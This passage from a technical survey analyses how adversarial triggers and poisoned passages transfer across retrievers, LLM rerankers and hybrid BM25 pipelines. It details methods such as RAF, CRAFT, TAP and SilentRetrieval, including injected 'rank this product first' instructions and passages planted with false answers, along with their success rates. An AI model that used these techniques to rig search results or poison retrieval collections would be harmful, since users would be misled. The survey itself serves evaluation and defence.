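Universal triggers are harder to transfer because query words are the part of a trigger that transfers most reliably between retrievers, and a phrase meant for all queries can't contain the words of each one. The effect of query words may also explain why the query-specific sentences in *Led to Mislead* did fairly well on Qwen3-Embedding, although they also had the advantage of promoting documents that were already somewhat relevant.

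An attack is more likely to succeed with more passages, since only one has to succeed for each query. In the 2025 reproduction, the white-box success rate on one of the DPR models was 0.0% with one passage, 11.3% with ten and 31.5% with 50. The number of passages matters relative to the size of the collection. Fifty passages were 1.4% of NFCorpus but only 0.002% of Natural Questions, and this difference alone could explain why DIGA's transfer rates look better than those in the two all-pairs studies. For an audit of a single page, even the low rates from 50 passages overstate the chance of success.

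The success threshold has a similar effect. A top-20 passage is in the top 0.5% of NFCorpus but the top 0.0007% of Natural Questions. None of these studies reports the rank of passages that missed the threshold. A passage that rose from the bottom of the list to rank 500 on a second retriever would show real transfer but count as a failure in every study.

Transfer was limited even between related models. The Phantom passage's 16% from Contriever to its fine-tuned version is the best result for such models, but HotFlip passages for general queries had at most a minimal effect on the same pair in the 2025 reproduction. The Phantom passage targeted narrower queries and may have contained the name in the query, so the relationship between the models may not fully explain its success. A better test would use retrievers that differ in only one respect, such as the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding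 or two training runs of the same model. Li and colleagues (2026) attacked all three Qwen3-Embedding sizes with white-box access but did not report whether passages made for one size worked on another.

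## Transfer to LLM rerankers

Triggers found on one small open LLM can work almost as well on others of similar size, but they had no clear effect on GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model. Triggers from small BERT-type rankers lose most of their effect on an LLM reranker. Sentences that a language model writes for a known query keep more of their effect, probably because they are about the query.

### From one open LLM to another

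Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, tested a method called RAF (Rank Anything First) on product search. An LLM receives a shopping request and ten products of one type, such as cameras, and ranks them. RAF appends 30 tokens to the description of one product. It picks the tokens one at a time, using the source model's gradients to shortlist candidates and then balancing the goal of ranking the product first against the goal of making the text read naturally. Each trigger is made for one product, so none is universal.

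The researchers compared RAF with StealthRank (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which has similar goals but searches over continuous values and then converts them into words.

To test transfer, Xing and colleagues made triggers for the cameras on Llama-3.1-8B and ran them on four other models, shuffling the products for each run. The table gives the promoted camera's average rank, so lower is better. It also includes results for triggers made on the target model itself, for comparison.

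| Target | RAF, made on Llama | RAF, made on target | StealthRank, made on Llama | StealthRank, made on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 4.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 | 6.10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | | 5.95 | |

RAF's average rank changed by +0.12 on Mistral, +0.55 on DeepSeek and −0.05 on Vicuna. With ten products, the average rank without a trigger should be 5.5, so the transfer ratios are 94%, 74% and 102%.

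Triggers made on DeepSeek itself did only slightly better than the transferred ones, so poor transfer explains little of the lower ratio on DeepSeek. On Vicuna, the triggers from Llama beat Vicuna's own. Mistral is the only open target where an attacker would have gained much from having the target's weights. StealthRank's transfer is hard to judge because the method barely worked on its source model, where its average rank of 5.20 was only 0.3 places better than the expected 5.5.

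Xing and colleagues attribute RAF's transfer to its use of natural language, since text that is fluent to one model is fluent to others. The content may matter more. One of their printed triggers claims that a novel won the Pulitzer Prize, which might raise its rank with any model that takes quality into account. Fluency alone did little on Llama. A version of RAF that optimised only for readability produced equally fluent text, but its average rank across all three product types was 5.81, compared with 3.69 for full RAF.

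The researchers also found that triggers for different products sometimes converged on the same phrases, such as "stainless steel body" and "user-friendly interface". They count this as a failure because duplicate phrases are easy to detect. However, a phrase that promotes several products is close to a universal trigger, at least within one product type. A useful next step would be to test one such phrase unchanged on many products and models.

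### Closed models

On GPT-5.1, neither RAF nor StealthRank achieved an average rank better than the 5.5 expected without a trigger. Xing and colleagues say they do not claim that RAF reliably compromises closed rerankers, and they regard robust attacks on such models as an open problem. They still consider natural triggers partially effective there, partly because RAF's average was slightly better than StealthRank's. But the gap of 0.19 places is smaller than the standard error expected from random ranking. A rank drawn at random from 1 to 10 has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so an average over 100 runs (ten cameras in ten orders each) would have a standard error of about 0.3.

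The 5.5 is calculated on the assumption that the model always lists all ten products, but LLMs sometimes leave one out. An example in the StealthRank paper has a camera at rank 11, presumably because Llama omitted it. Omissions would raise the average rank without a trigger above 5.5, so the trigger may have a small effect on GPT-5.1. Running GPT-5.1 on the unedited descriptions would show whether it does.

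*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) reports an earlier, more successful test on a closed system. Texts made on GPT-4 Turbo and placed on real web pages generally raised the promoted products in Perplexity, an AI search engine. This attack differs from RAF and StealthRank, which aim for text that looks like part of the description. When Tang and colleagues reran it on four small open LLMs, between half and three quarters of its texts contained overt wording such as "top choice" or "recommend", which an LLM may treat as an instruction.

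GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and there appears to be no published transfer test of this kind on a newer closed model.

### CRAFT on five rankers

The widest published comparison that includes an LLM reranker covers CRAFT, a method Bigdeli and colleagues introduced in *Led to Mislead*. CRAFT inserts one sentence of about 20 tokens into the document to promote. An LLM creates training examples by writing candidate sentences based on a query, that document and the five top-ranked passages. MiniLM ranks the edited documents, and the LLM revises unsuccessful sentences for up to five rounds.

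The researchers then trained a second LLM, first on the best examples and then on pairs of sentences in which one had lifted the document into MiniLM's top ten and the other had not. The second step raised the share of mid-ranked documents reaching MiniLM's top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%. Testing the LLM on another ranker before and after that step would show how much of the gain is specific to MiniLM.

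The target models include Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6 billion parameters, and RankZephyr, the LLM reranker, with 7 billion. RankZephyr is listed in the paper's tables as "RankLLM", after the software that runs it. The next table shows results for the stronger of two CRAFT versions on MS MARCO. Mid-ranked documents started at ranks 51 to 100 on MiniLM, and bottom-ranked ones at 996 to 1000.

| Ranker | Mid-ranked: success rate | Mid-ranked: mean rank change | Mid-ranked: in top ten | Bottom-ranked: success rate | Bottom-ranked: mean rank change | Bottom-ranked: in top ten |
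|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (source) | 99.4% | 59.7 | 44.5% | 100.0% | 940.5 | 22.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 97.6% | 113.5 | 43.1% | 99.5% | 711.6 | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | 97.7% | 100.6 | 43.1% | 99.8% | 658.2 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 98.5% | 129.1 | 27.6% | 100.0% | 658.7 | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | 88.7% | 37.9 | 19.0% | 99.6% | 742.7 | 5.6% |

Most of the effect carried over to the other two cross-encoders, DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA. On RankZephyr, the share of mid-ranked documents that reached the top ten was less than half the share on MiniLM. Mean rank changes are a poor measure of transfer because the same documents started at different ranks on each model.

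Probably few documents, if any, were in RankZephyr's top ten before the edit. PRADA, the synonym-swapping attack, hardly moved the mid-ranked documents on RankZephyr and left only 0.3% of them in the top ten.

Bigdeli and colleagues take the smaller mean rise of mid-ranked documents as a sign that LLM rerankers are more robust. The evidence is less clear for bottom-ranked documents. Slightly more of them reached the top ten on RankZephyr than on Qwen3-Embedding, but on the TREC 2019 queries fewer did (23.5% on RankZephyr and 26.5% on Qwen3-Embedding).

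RankZephyr is a good target because it ranks well. Abdallah and colleagues report a quality score of 74.2 for it on the 2019 queries, close to GPT-4's 75.6. In the same evaluation, Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose model, scores only 47.1 when it orders lists, below the 50.6 reported elsewhere for BM25. A trigger that works on such a weak ranker may not work on a good one.

CRAFT's results provide little evidence about triggers found by a token search. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", CRAFT inserted a sentence about the process of filling out income tax returns, which nearly restates the query, and the document rose from rank 72 to 4. A reranker that rewards this insertion may be overvaluing one relevant sentence in a poor document, but it isn't reacting to a quirk inherited from MiniLM. Bigdeli and colleagues report no control with random words or with an ordinary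 sentence about the query, so the benefit of training against MiniLM is unknown for every target model.

### Triggers from small rankers on RankZephyr

The baselines in the same study are more informative about found triggers. They include query-specific triggers made with PAT and with the method of Wang and colleagues, and sentences from IDEM and EMPRA. The table shows the share of mid-ranked documents that reached the top ten on the TREC 2019 queries. The MiniLM column is a reference point because MiniLM was the study's main target, but it may not be the source model for every method.

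| Method | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 42.1% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 3.7% |
| PAT | 3.6% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| IDEM | 63.9% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 31.9% | 23.2% |
| EMPRA | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.1% | 49.9% | 32.1% |
| CRAFT | 79.5% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 53.7% | 41.1% |

The triggers from Wang and colleagues' method worked well on all three cross-encoders but lost almost all their effect on RankZephyr, where their top-ten share was 9% of their share on MiniLM. For the three sentence methods, the figure was 36% for IDEM, 41% for EMPRA and 52% for CRAFT. PAT did so poorly on MiniLM that its low result on RankZephyr is not evidence about transfer.

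On the MS MARCO queries, the triggers from Wang and colleagues' method raised only 27.1% of mid-ranked documents on RankZephyr, and the mean rank change was −0.5. Among bottom-ranked documents, 79.2% rose, by an average of 224.1 places, but only 0.1% reached the top ten. These rises can't be attributed to the trigger search because there were no controls for random words or for the query words alone.

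These results don't show why the triggers fail. RankZephyr differs from MiniLM in size, training and the way it compares documents. It may have none of the weaknesses that the search exploited, or it may share them but rank the documents lower because the added text is incoherent. Running one LLM both as a single-document scorer and as a list ranker would at least separate the effect of the list format from the effects of size and training.

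### Single scores, pairs and lists

When an LLM scores each document separately, a trigger can change only the score of its own document, and the order in which the model receives the candidates makes no difference. When the LLM ranks documents in pairs or lists, it reads the trigger alongside competing documents, so the trigger may also change how the model orders those competitors.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, studied a related task, judging the quality of summaries and dialogue replies, in which the model either scored each text alone or compared two texts. They searched for universal phrases on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter LLM, and appended them to the texts. With single scores, four added words raised the average rating of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. When the model compared pairs, the best phrase raised a text's average probability of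 winning only from 50% to 57%. They suggest that pairwise comparison is harder to attack because one phrase has to work against every possible competitor.

Some comparison formats can still be vulnerable. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied hand-written instructions to favour the document that contains them, rather than found triggers. Rerankers that pick the best of a small set were more vulnerable than those that choose between two documents or order a list.

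Earlier experiments by Qian and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues repeated, found that the best wording also depended on the ranking format. An instruction to name the document as most relevant tended to work well when the LLM compared documents in pairs, while one that redefined relevance could work better when it ranked a list. A phrase's failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that it will fail in another, even with the same LLM.

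Yin and colleagues also found that larger LLMs were generally more vulnerable to these instructions, and that Flan-T5 models resisted them well. But Raina and colleagues' phrases worked strongly on a Flan-T5 model that scored texts one at a time. The two studies differ in task, format and type of text, so their results may not conflict. Together they show that resistance to written instructions does not guarantee resistance to phrases found by a search.

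These tests also define success differently. In the basic test, Yin and colleagues gave the model two or four documents and counted a success if the edited one came first. In the second, they put the instruction in every non-relevant document, had the model rerank full candidate lists, and measured the loss in ranking quality. A high success rate did not always come with a large loss. Neither figure can be used to calculate how many places one edited document would gain.

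Long lists add another complication. Bigdeli and colleagues ran RankZephyr with the same overlapping windows as RankGPT, so in a list of 1,000, a document in last place must finish in the top half of 98 windows in a row to reach the final one. If its chance of doing so were 99% each time, it would reach the final window with probability

0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 37%

At 95% per window, the probability would fall to 0.7%, although the document would still rise by roughly 190 places on average. In practice the chance varies between windows, because competition usually gets stronger towards the top. The calculation still shows how a trigger can give a document a large mean rise on a list reranker but almost never move it onto the first page.

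### The order of the candidates

The published results for StealthRank show how unstable these measurements can be. For triggers made and tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues report an average rank of 1.0 for cameras and 1.8 for coffee machines. Xing and colleagues reran the method and got 5.20 for cameras and 7.34 for coffee machines.

Xing and colleagues say the original evaluation always put the promoted product last in the list, and that they shuffled the products to remove this bias. Tang and colleagues say they put the promoted product last only while making the triggers, and in a random position for evaluation. These accounts conflict, so candidate order may not explain the gap.

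The choice of trigger may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues kept the version with the best rank from each round of the search, which favours lucky results when rankings are unstable, as they were here. In one of their examples, replacing "a" with "user" took a camera from first place to not being mentioned. Xing and colleagues found that StealthRank's best triggers often came from early in the search, so a rerun that stops at a different point could give very different results. RAF and StealthRank also did worse in a full pipeline, which the next section covers.

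To keep order effects out of a transfer test, the tester can rank the original and the edited document in the same K random orders and average the differences:

Δ = (1/K) Σₖ [rank(q, d; oₖ) − rank(q, d + t; oₖ)]

Here oₖ is the k-th order of the candidates. Using the same orders for both versions cancels much of the variation. For a real system, the tester should also run the order that the system's first stage produces, because users never see results from a shuffled list. In the CRAFT study, the document groups reflect MiniLM's ranking, so a "bottom-ranked" document may have been much higher in RankZephyr's input list.

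The tester also needs a rule for handling failed outputs. Yin and colleagues calculated success rates only from valid answers. If a trigger often causes the LLM to omit documents or return a broken list, excluding those cases can make the trigger look more reliable than it is. The results should include the share of invalid outputs with and without the trigger.

### The missing test of universal triggers

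No published study appears to have taken a universal trigger from monoBERT or monoT5 and tested it unchanged on an LLM reranker. The RankZephyr comparison used triggers made for known queries. Hand-picked words such as "relevant:", which promoted passages on monoT5, would be easy to test this way.

The closest result is from Raina and colleagues, who took their universal phrases for scoring texts individually from FlanT5-xl and tested them on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All the models were very susceptible when judging whether a dialogue reply continued the conversation well. The phrases were less effective on the stronger models when the question was about overall quality, and results for summaries were mixed. The abstract's claim that transferred phrases produce maximum scores regardless of the text therefore holds only in the best cases.

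GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because the later words in longer phrases were overfitted to FlanT5-xl. A test on rerankers should therefore include shortened versions of a trigger, chosen before running the target model.

This shows that a phrase from a T5-type model can affect LLMs of a different design. But FlanT5-xl is a general LLM that follows a prompt, unlike monoT5, which is a ranker trained on relevance labels. A quality judge also scores text without a search query, so a phrase that sounds like praise could raise its scores without making a document look relevant to a query.

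Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, also did not assume that the query was known, and they transferred added tokens between LLMs. They made separate tokens for each document to hide it from LLM-based dense retrievers. Hiding a document only requires moving its vector away from its topic, while a universal promotion trigger has to make many documents look relevant to queries on unrelated subjects.

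## Testing whole pipelines that include BM25

A trigger that works on a neural ranker may achieve little in a search system that also uses BM25, because words outside the query never raise a BM25 score. How much this protects the system depends on how it combines its rankers and on whether the document or the trigger contains query words.

### What added words do to a BM25 score

BM25 comes from a probabilistic theory of relevance, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out at length. A common form of the formula is

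BM25(q, d) = Σ_w IDF(w) · f(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the query words w. Here f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in document d, |d| is the length of the document in words, and L is the average document length in the collection. The weight IDF(w) is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ sets how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b sets the strength of the length penalty.

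A word that is not in the query adds no term to the sum, but it increases |d|, which is in the denominator of every term. The score therefore falls if the document contains any query word and otherwise stays at zero. (If b is 0, there is no length penalty, so the score doesn't change.) Many systems strip word endings before matching, so "eruptions" in a trigger may still match "eruption" in the query.

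Take k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, and suppose a query word occurs twice in a 60-word document of average length. Leaving out the IDF weight, which one edit hardly affects, the word contributes

2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.375

Five unrelated words lengthen the document to 65 words and cut the contribution by 2.3%:

2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.275) = 1.344

If one of the five is the query word itself, the contribution rises by about 12%:

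3 × 2.2 / (3 + 1.275) = 1.544

Adding a query word that the document lacked would raise that word's contribution from 0 to 0.967, almost six times the gain from that third occurrence. A trigger therefore raises a BM25 score most effectively by supplying missing query words. Adding 30 unrelated words would lengthen the document and cut the original contribution by 12%.

A loss of 2.3% can still lower a document's rank when many documents have similar scores, which would explain the average falls of 22 places that Parry and colleagues measured.

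### Fused rankings and cascades

Some hybrid pipelines run BM25 and a dense retriever side by side and merge the two lists. A popular way to do this is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, found to beat each of the systems it combined. It ignores the original scores and uses only the ranks. PyTerrier's *Result Fusion*, a documentation page for a search toolkit, gives the calculation as

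RRF(d) = Σᵣ 1 / (k + rankᵣ(d))

where the sum runs over the lists and k is a constant, often 60. The next table applies it to some invented ranks.

| Document | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic page with a trigger | 5 | 822 | 0.0165 |
| Ordinary page without a trigger | 30 | 30 | 0.0222 |
| Page with good keywords, before the trigger | 200 | 20 | 0.0163 |
| The same page, after the trigger | 5 | 22 | 0.0276 |

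The off-topic page reaches fifth place in the dense list but still finishes below a page that is 30th in both lists. Even first place in the dense list would score only 1/61, or 0.0164, which is less than the score of any document in the top 61 of both lists.

When its trigger is added, the page with good keywords drops two places in the BM25 list but rises 195 in the dense list. Its fused score rises from about that of a page ranked 62nd in both lists to about that of a page ranked 12th or 13th in both. Fusion therefore reduces the effect of triggers much more on irrelevant documents than on pages that already match the query. Most trigger experiments promote irrelevant documents, while a site owner would more likely promote a relevant one.

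In a cascade, where a reranker reorders BM25's candidates, BM25 only determines which documents the reranker sees. The off-topic page at rank 822 reaches the reranker if BM25 passes on 1,000 documents, but not if it passes on only 100. If the page does reach a reranker that is vulnerable to the trigger, the reranker could put it first. The trigger also lowers a document's BM25 rank, but this matters only near the cut-off, where a fall of 22 places can exclude a document that BM25 would otherwise have passed on.

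Testing a hybrid pipeline requires re-indexing the edited document and running every stage again. Recording the document's rank after each stage, before and after the edit, shows at which stage a trigger gained or lost its effect.

### Seven attacks in a full pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole pipeline on Amazon product search. BM25 or a dense retriever picks ten products, and the LLM Qwen3-8B reorders them, reads the top five and recommends three. The same team ran the study of hand-written instructions in the previous section.

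They drew 200 queries for each retriever. For each query, they edited the product that the normal pipeline ranked tenth and, in a separate run, the product it ranked sixth. Neither product would have reached the final stage without the edit. After each edit, they re-indexed the collection and reran all the stages. For comparison, they ran a version with fixed candidates, in which the edited product kept its place in the reranker's input even if the edit changed its retrieval score.

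Three of the seven attacks, RAF, StealthRank and the older STS, use gradients to search for tokens. STS's output is mostly unreadable. Yin and colleagues made the triggers for all three on Qwen3-8B itself, which gave the attacks the best possible access to the model. Three other attacks, TAP and two versions of CORE, use an LLM to write and revise the text. TAP is the method that earlier raised products in Perplexity. One version of CORE produces text in the style of a product review, and the other in the style of a reasoned recommendation. The seventh attack appends a fixed instruction to rank the product first.

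The table gives the results for products that started in tenth place. Each cell lists BM25 first and the dense retriever second. Survival means the edited product stayed in the retriever's top ten, and success means the LLM recommended it.

| Attack | Survival | Success, fixed candidates | Success, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 50.5% / 68.0% | 41.0% / 46.0% | 12.0% / 17.5% |
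| CORE, review | 89.5% / 95.0% | 51.5% / 58.5% | 46.5% / 47.0% |
| CORE, reasoning | 91.0% / 98.5% | 44.5% / 54.5% | 48.0% / 59.0% |
| TAP | 89.5% / 87.0% | 57.0% / 56.5% | 39.5% / 41.0% |
| StealthRank | 74.0% / 79.5% | 2.0% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| RAF | 78.0% / 75.5% | 1.5% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 1.5% |
| STS | 66.5% / 76.0% | 2.0% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 1.0% |

Of the attacks, the fixed instruction hurt retrieval the most. It was the strongest attack on the reranker when the candidate set was held constant, lifting products from tenth place to an average rank of 3.8. But it is a block of text unrelated to the query, and it pushed half of the products out of BM25's top ten.

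Among attacks with an appreciable effect, only the reasoning version of CORE did better in the full pipeline than with fixed candidates. Its texts repeat the user's query several times, so the retriever ranked the edited products higher instead of dropping them.

BM25 was not much stricter than the dense retriever. On the 55 queries in both samples, Yin and colleagues found a consistent difference only for the reasoning version of CORE, which ranked about two places higher with dense retrieval. RAF lost slightly more products at the dense retriever than at BM25. This makes sense if the main problem is extra text unrelated to the query, because such text also moves a document's vector away from the query.

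Survival also depends on how close a product starts to the cut-off. Across all attacks, the survival rate averaged 80% for products that started tenth and 89% for those that started sixth. All of these products started in the retriever's top ten, so the rate could only fall from 100%, and the experiment can't show whether a trigger would bring in a product from outside. It also had no control with random words, so some of the losses may be unrelated to the triggers' particular wording.

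The stages interact. Yin and colleagues moved the edited products between sixth and tenth place in the LLM's input and found that the reranking step favoured the later position, while the recommending step favoured the earlier one. For the fixed instruction, the later position raised the share of products in the reranker's top three by about 35 percentage points. A slightly lower retrieval rank could therefore help a trigger at the next stage, provided the document stays among the candidates.

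### Why RAF and StealthRank did so much worse than before

Yin and colleagues report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks falls below 2% in the full pipeline. This holds for most of the results for tenth-placed products, although RAF reached 2.5% with BM25. It does not hold for sixth-placed products, where success rates ranged from 2.0% to 6.5%.

Even with fixed candidates, where every edited product reached the reranker, these attacks succeeded only 0.5% to 2.5% of the time. Retrieval removed about a quarter of the products, but almost none of them would have succeeded anyway, so retrieval does not explain why the attacks failed.

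The original papers report much larger effects:

| Method and test | Average rank of the promoted product |
|---|---|
| StealthRank, tested by Tang and colleagues | 1.46 to 2.50 |
| StealthRank, tested by Xing and colleagues | 4.34 to 7.34 |
| RAF, tested by Xing and colleagues | 2.36 to 5.33 |
| Both, Yin and colleagues, fixed candidates | 9.2 to 9.4 |
| Both, Yin and colleagues, full pipeline | 10.1 to 10.6 |

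The products in the last two rows started in tenth place, so the triggers raised them by less than one place on average when the candidates were fixed. In the full pipeline, the products ended up slightly lower than they began.

The choice of products probably explains much of the gap. Tang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues promoted products regardless of where the LLM would have ranked them, so a typical product would start near the middle of its list of eight or ten. Yin and colleagues picked products that the LLM had already ranked below most of the alternatives. Many of these were poor matches for the query, because the researchers balanced the sample between exact matches, substitutes, accessories and irrelevant items.

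The task also differed. RAF and StealthRank look for tokens that make the LLM begin its answer with the product's name. The reranker in the new pipeline has to return a list of passage numbers, so a trigger that makes a name more likely may not affect the order.

Another test by Yin and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They skipped the reranker and gave all ten products directly to the recommending LLM, with a prompt adapted from the earlier papers. RAF succeeded for 2.2% of the tenth-placed products and 12.8% of the sixth-placed ones, while picking three of the ten at random would give a success rate of 30%. So these triggers could not make up for a poor starting position even when the task was close to the original one. The remaining differences, such as the LLM and the search settings, may also have contributed.

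The source and target were the same LLM, so these failures show that a trigger can lose its effect when only the prompt and the documents change, not that it fails to transfer between models. The earlier finding that RAF transfers well between small open LLMs therefore applies to one kind of prompt and to products with an average chance of ranking well.

### Passages that keep most of their effect

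*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports far better transfer with rewritten documents. For each query, the method takes the top-ranked passage, changes some of its words using the gradients of the dense retriever Contriever, and then has an LLM add a sentence containing a false answer. It rejects changes that make the text too unnatural. Qian then adds these documents as new passages to a collection of 361,000, one for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries.

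Qian then tested the finished passages on five other retrievers. The table shows the share of queries for which the planted passage ranked in the top ten.

| Retriever | Top-ten share | Relative to Contriever |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (source) | 84.6% | |
| DPR | 72.8% | 86% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 80% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 76% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 73% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 68% |

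These rates are much higher than those of the HotFlip passages in the dense-retriever studies, which almost never succeeded on a second model. The starting text probably accounts for much of the difference. Like Li and Lupart's random-replacement texts, each of these passages began as one that already ranked first, so the edits only had to keep it near the top. Testing the unedited passages, and the passages with only the false sentence added, on all five targets would show how much the optimisation contributed.

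Qian did run the second of these controls on Contriever. Without the optimised word changes, only 38.2% of passages were in the top ten after the false sentence was added. With the changes, exactly 84.6% were in the top ten, whether the passage had no added sentence, one from a fixed template or a tailored one. Each version has a different vector, so three identical results are surprising, and the claim that the optimisation fully protects the passage from the added sentence needs replication.

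The next comparison adds BM25 and a MiniLM reranker to the pipeline.

| Pipeline | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever only | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| Hybrid of BM25 and dense retriever | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| Hybrid and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% |

BM25 lowered the top-ten share by only 5.4 percentage points, probably because passages that start from the best match for a query tend to keep many of its words. The reranker lowered it by 11.4 points, and the two together by 17.3. Larger rerankers protected slightly more. When paired with dense retrieval, a bigger MiniLM lowered the share to 68.9% and the base monoT5 lowered it to 68.4%.

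Qian also repeated the attack with the MiniLM reranker's scores included in the search. This raised the top-ten share from 73.2% to 79.4%, reversing about half of the drop the reranker had caused. Against the hybrid with a reranker, a search that also rewarded word overlap raised the share from 67.3% to 71.6%. These higher figures reflect tuning on the target rather than transfer, but they show that a defence may weaken once an attacker knows which rankers it uses.

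### How much protection a second ranker gives

Adding a ranker makes a pipeline harder to attack only to the extent that triggers succeed against it on different documents than against the existing ranker. Suppose a trigger succeeds on each of two rankers for 10% of documents. It succeeds on both for 1% of documents if the successes are independent, but for 10% if they occur on the same documents. Two cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO may be close to the second case, since triggers made on an imitation of MiniLM worked about as well on ELECTRA. BM25 has no learned weights through which it could share a neural ranker's quirks, so it should be a better complement.

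Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reports the strongest result for this defence. The attack plants a pair of documents in a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, and it succeeds if both appear in the top five for the target query. The hybrid system in this test does not use rank fusion. It scales the two scores to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

score = α · (dense score) + (1 − α) · (BM25 score)

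Documents optimised only for vector similarity succeeded in 19 of 50 attacks on the dense retriever alone. With BM25 added, none of the 50 succeeded, even when BM25's weight was only 30%. But an attack counted as successful only if both of its documents appeared, which makes the defence look stronger than it would against a single page. On the dense retriever alone, at least one of the two appeared in 72% of attacks.

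Thornton then optimised the documents for vector similarity and query words together. Both documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, at every BM25 weight tested. Thornton emphasises a success rate of 20% to 44%, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for unrelated queries. Someone promoting a page doesn't need this, so the 100% figure is the relevant one here, although it comes from a sample of only 2,000 documents, where competition is weaker. Thornton also compares the 20% to 44% with the original 38%, which uses a different measure. By the stricter measure, the first attack succeeded only 6% of the time on the dense retriever alone.

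A few query words can be enough to promote a document without any optimisation. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents made of query words followed by unrelated text. Their hybrid retriever used reciprocal rank fusion, with the constant 60, to combine BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that turns word counts into short vectors. On SciFact, a collection of about 5,200 scientific abstracts, one planted document containing the full query reached the top ten for every query.

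Partial knowledge of the query also worked. For 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words, Sung and colleagues planted five documents per query, each containing some randomly chosen query words. At least one document reached the hybrid's top ten for 39.5% of queries with two words and 89.5% with four. Both combined rankers depend on word counts, so they differ less from each other than BM25 does from a neural model. But the full-query result also held on BGE-small, a neural bi-encoder, where at least one of five documents made only of the query reached the top ten every time. These tests planted whole documents in small collections, and adding a few query words to a long page would have less effect. Query words also don't guarantee success on BM25, as the 2.9% top-20 rate of DIGA's passages showed.

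Filtering out documents that contain too many query words can block planted documents, but it also lowers normal ranking quality. Sung and colleagues rejected any document that contained at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity. This removed all the planted documents that contained the full query. The hybrid's normal ranking quality fell slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved on the medical collection NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, because many queries there have only two or three usable words and good documents contain them all. Planted documents with four query words still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% stopped most of these but cut ranking quality to below 0.1 on both collections.

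BM25 therefore helps protect against a universal trigger on an irrelevant page, since neither the trigger nor the page is likely to contain many of the query's words. It protects much less against query-specific triggers, and little against a universal trigger on a page that already matches the query. An operator can test the last case by adding the trigger to pages that BM25 ranks between about 10 and 50, then comparing their final positions with those the same pages get when random words are added instead.

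## Finding out why a trigger carries over or fails

The most likely reason a trigger works on a second ranker is that its words match the query, exactly or in meaning. A trigger that fails was most likely fitted too closely to one model's gradients during the search. Evidence for other explanations is weaker because many comparisons change the model, its training data and the position of the text at the same time.

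Some causes lie in the trigger's wording. A tester can look for these by changing the trigger and running it again on the same models.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Query words | Delete every word that shares a stem with a query word | The rise disappears on BM25 and the neural rankers |
| Synonyms and topic words | Run the same trigger on queries about another subject | The rise disappears on the neural rankers |
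| Words that suggest relevance | Replace them with unrelated words of similar length and frequency | The rise shrinks on every neural ranker |
| Prompt words | Replace the word but keep the format, as with "information:" for "relevant:" | The rise shrinks only on rankers with that prompt |
| Tokeniser pieces | Use a word with the same meaning but no piece in common | The rise disappears although the meaning is the same |
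| Position | Put the same text at the start, middle and end | The best position differs between source and target |
| Fitting to the source's gradients | Replace each word with a close synonym | The rise on the source collapses |

Causes that lie in the models, such as shared training data, require several models that differ in only one respect.

### Matching the query

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, traced how a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO turns matching words into a score. They built pairs of documents that differ by a small edit, such as adding "Quebec" or "Toronto" to the sentence "Quebec is a small city in Canada." They ran the model on both versions and copied the outputs of its attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words, one at a time from the edited run into the original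 run. If copying a head's output changed the score a lot, that head carried the effect of the added word.

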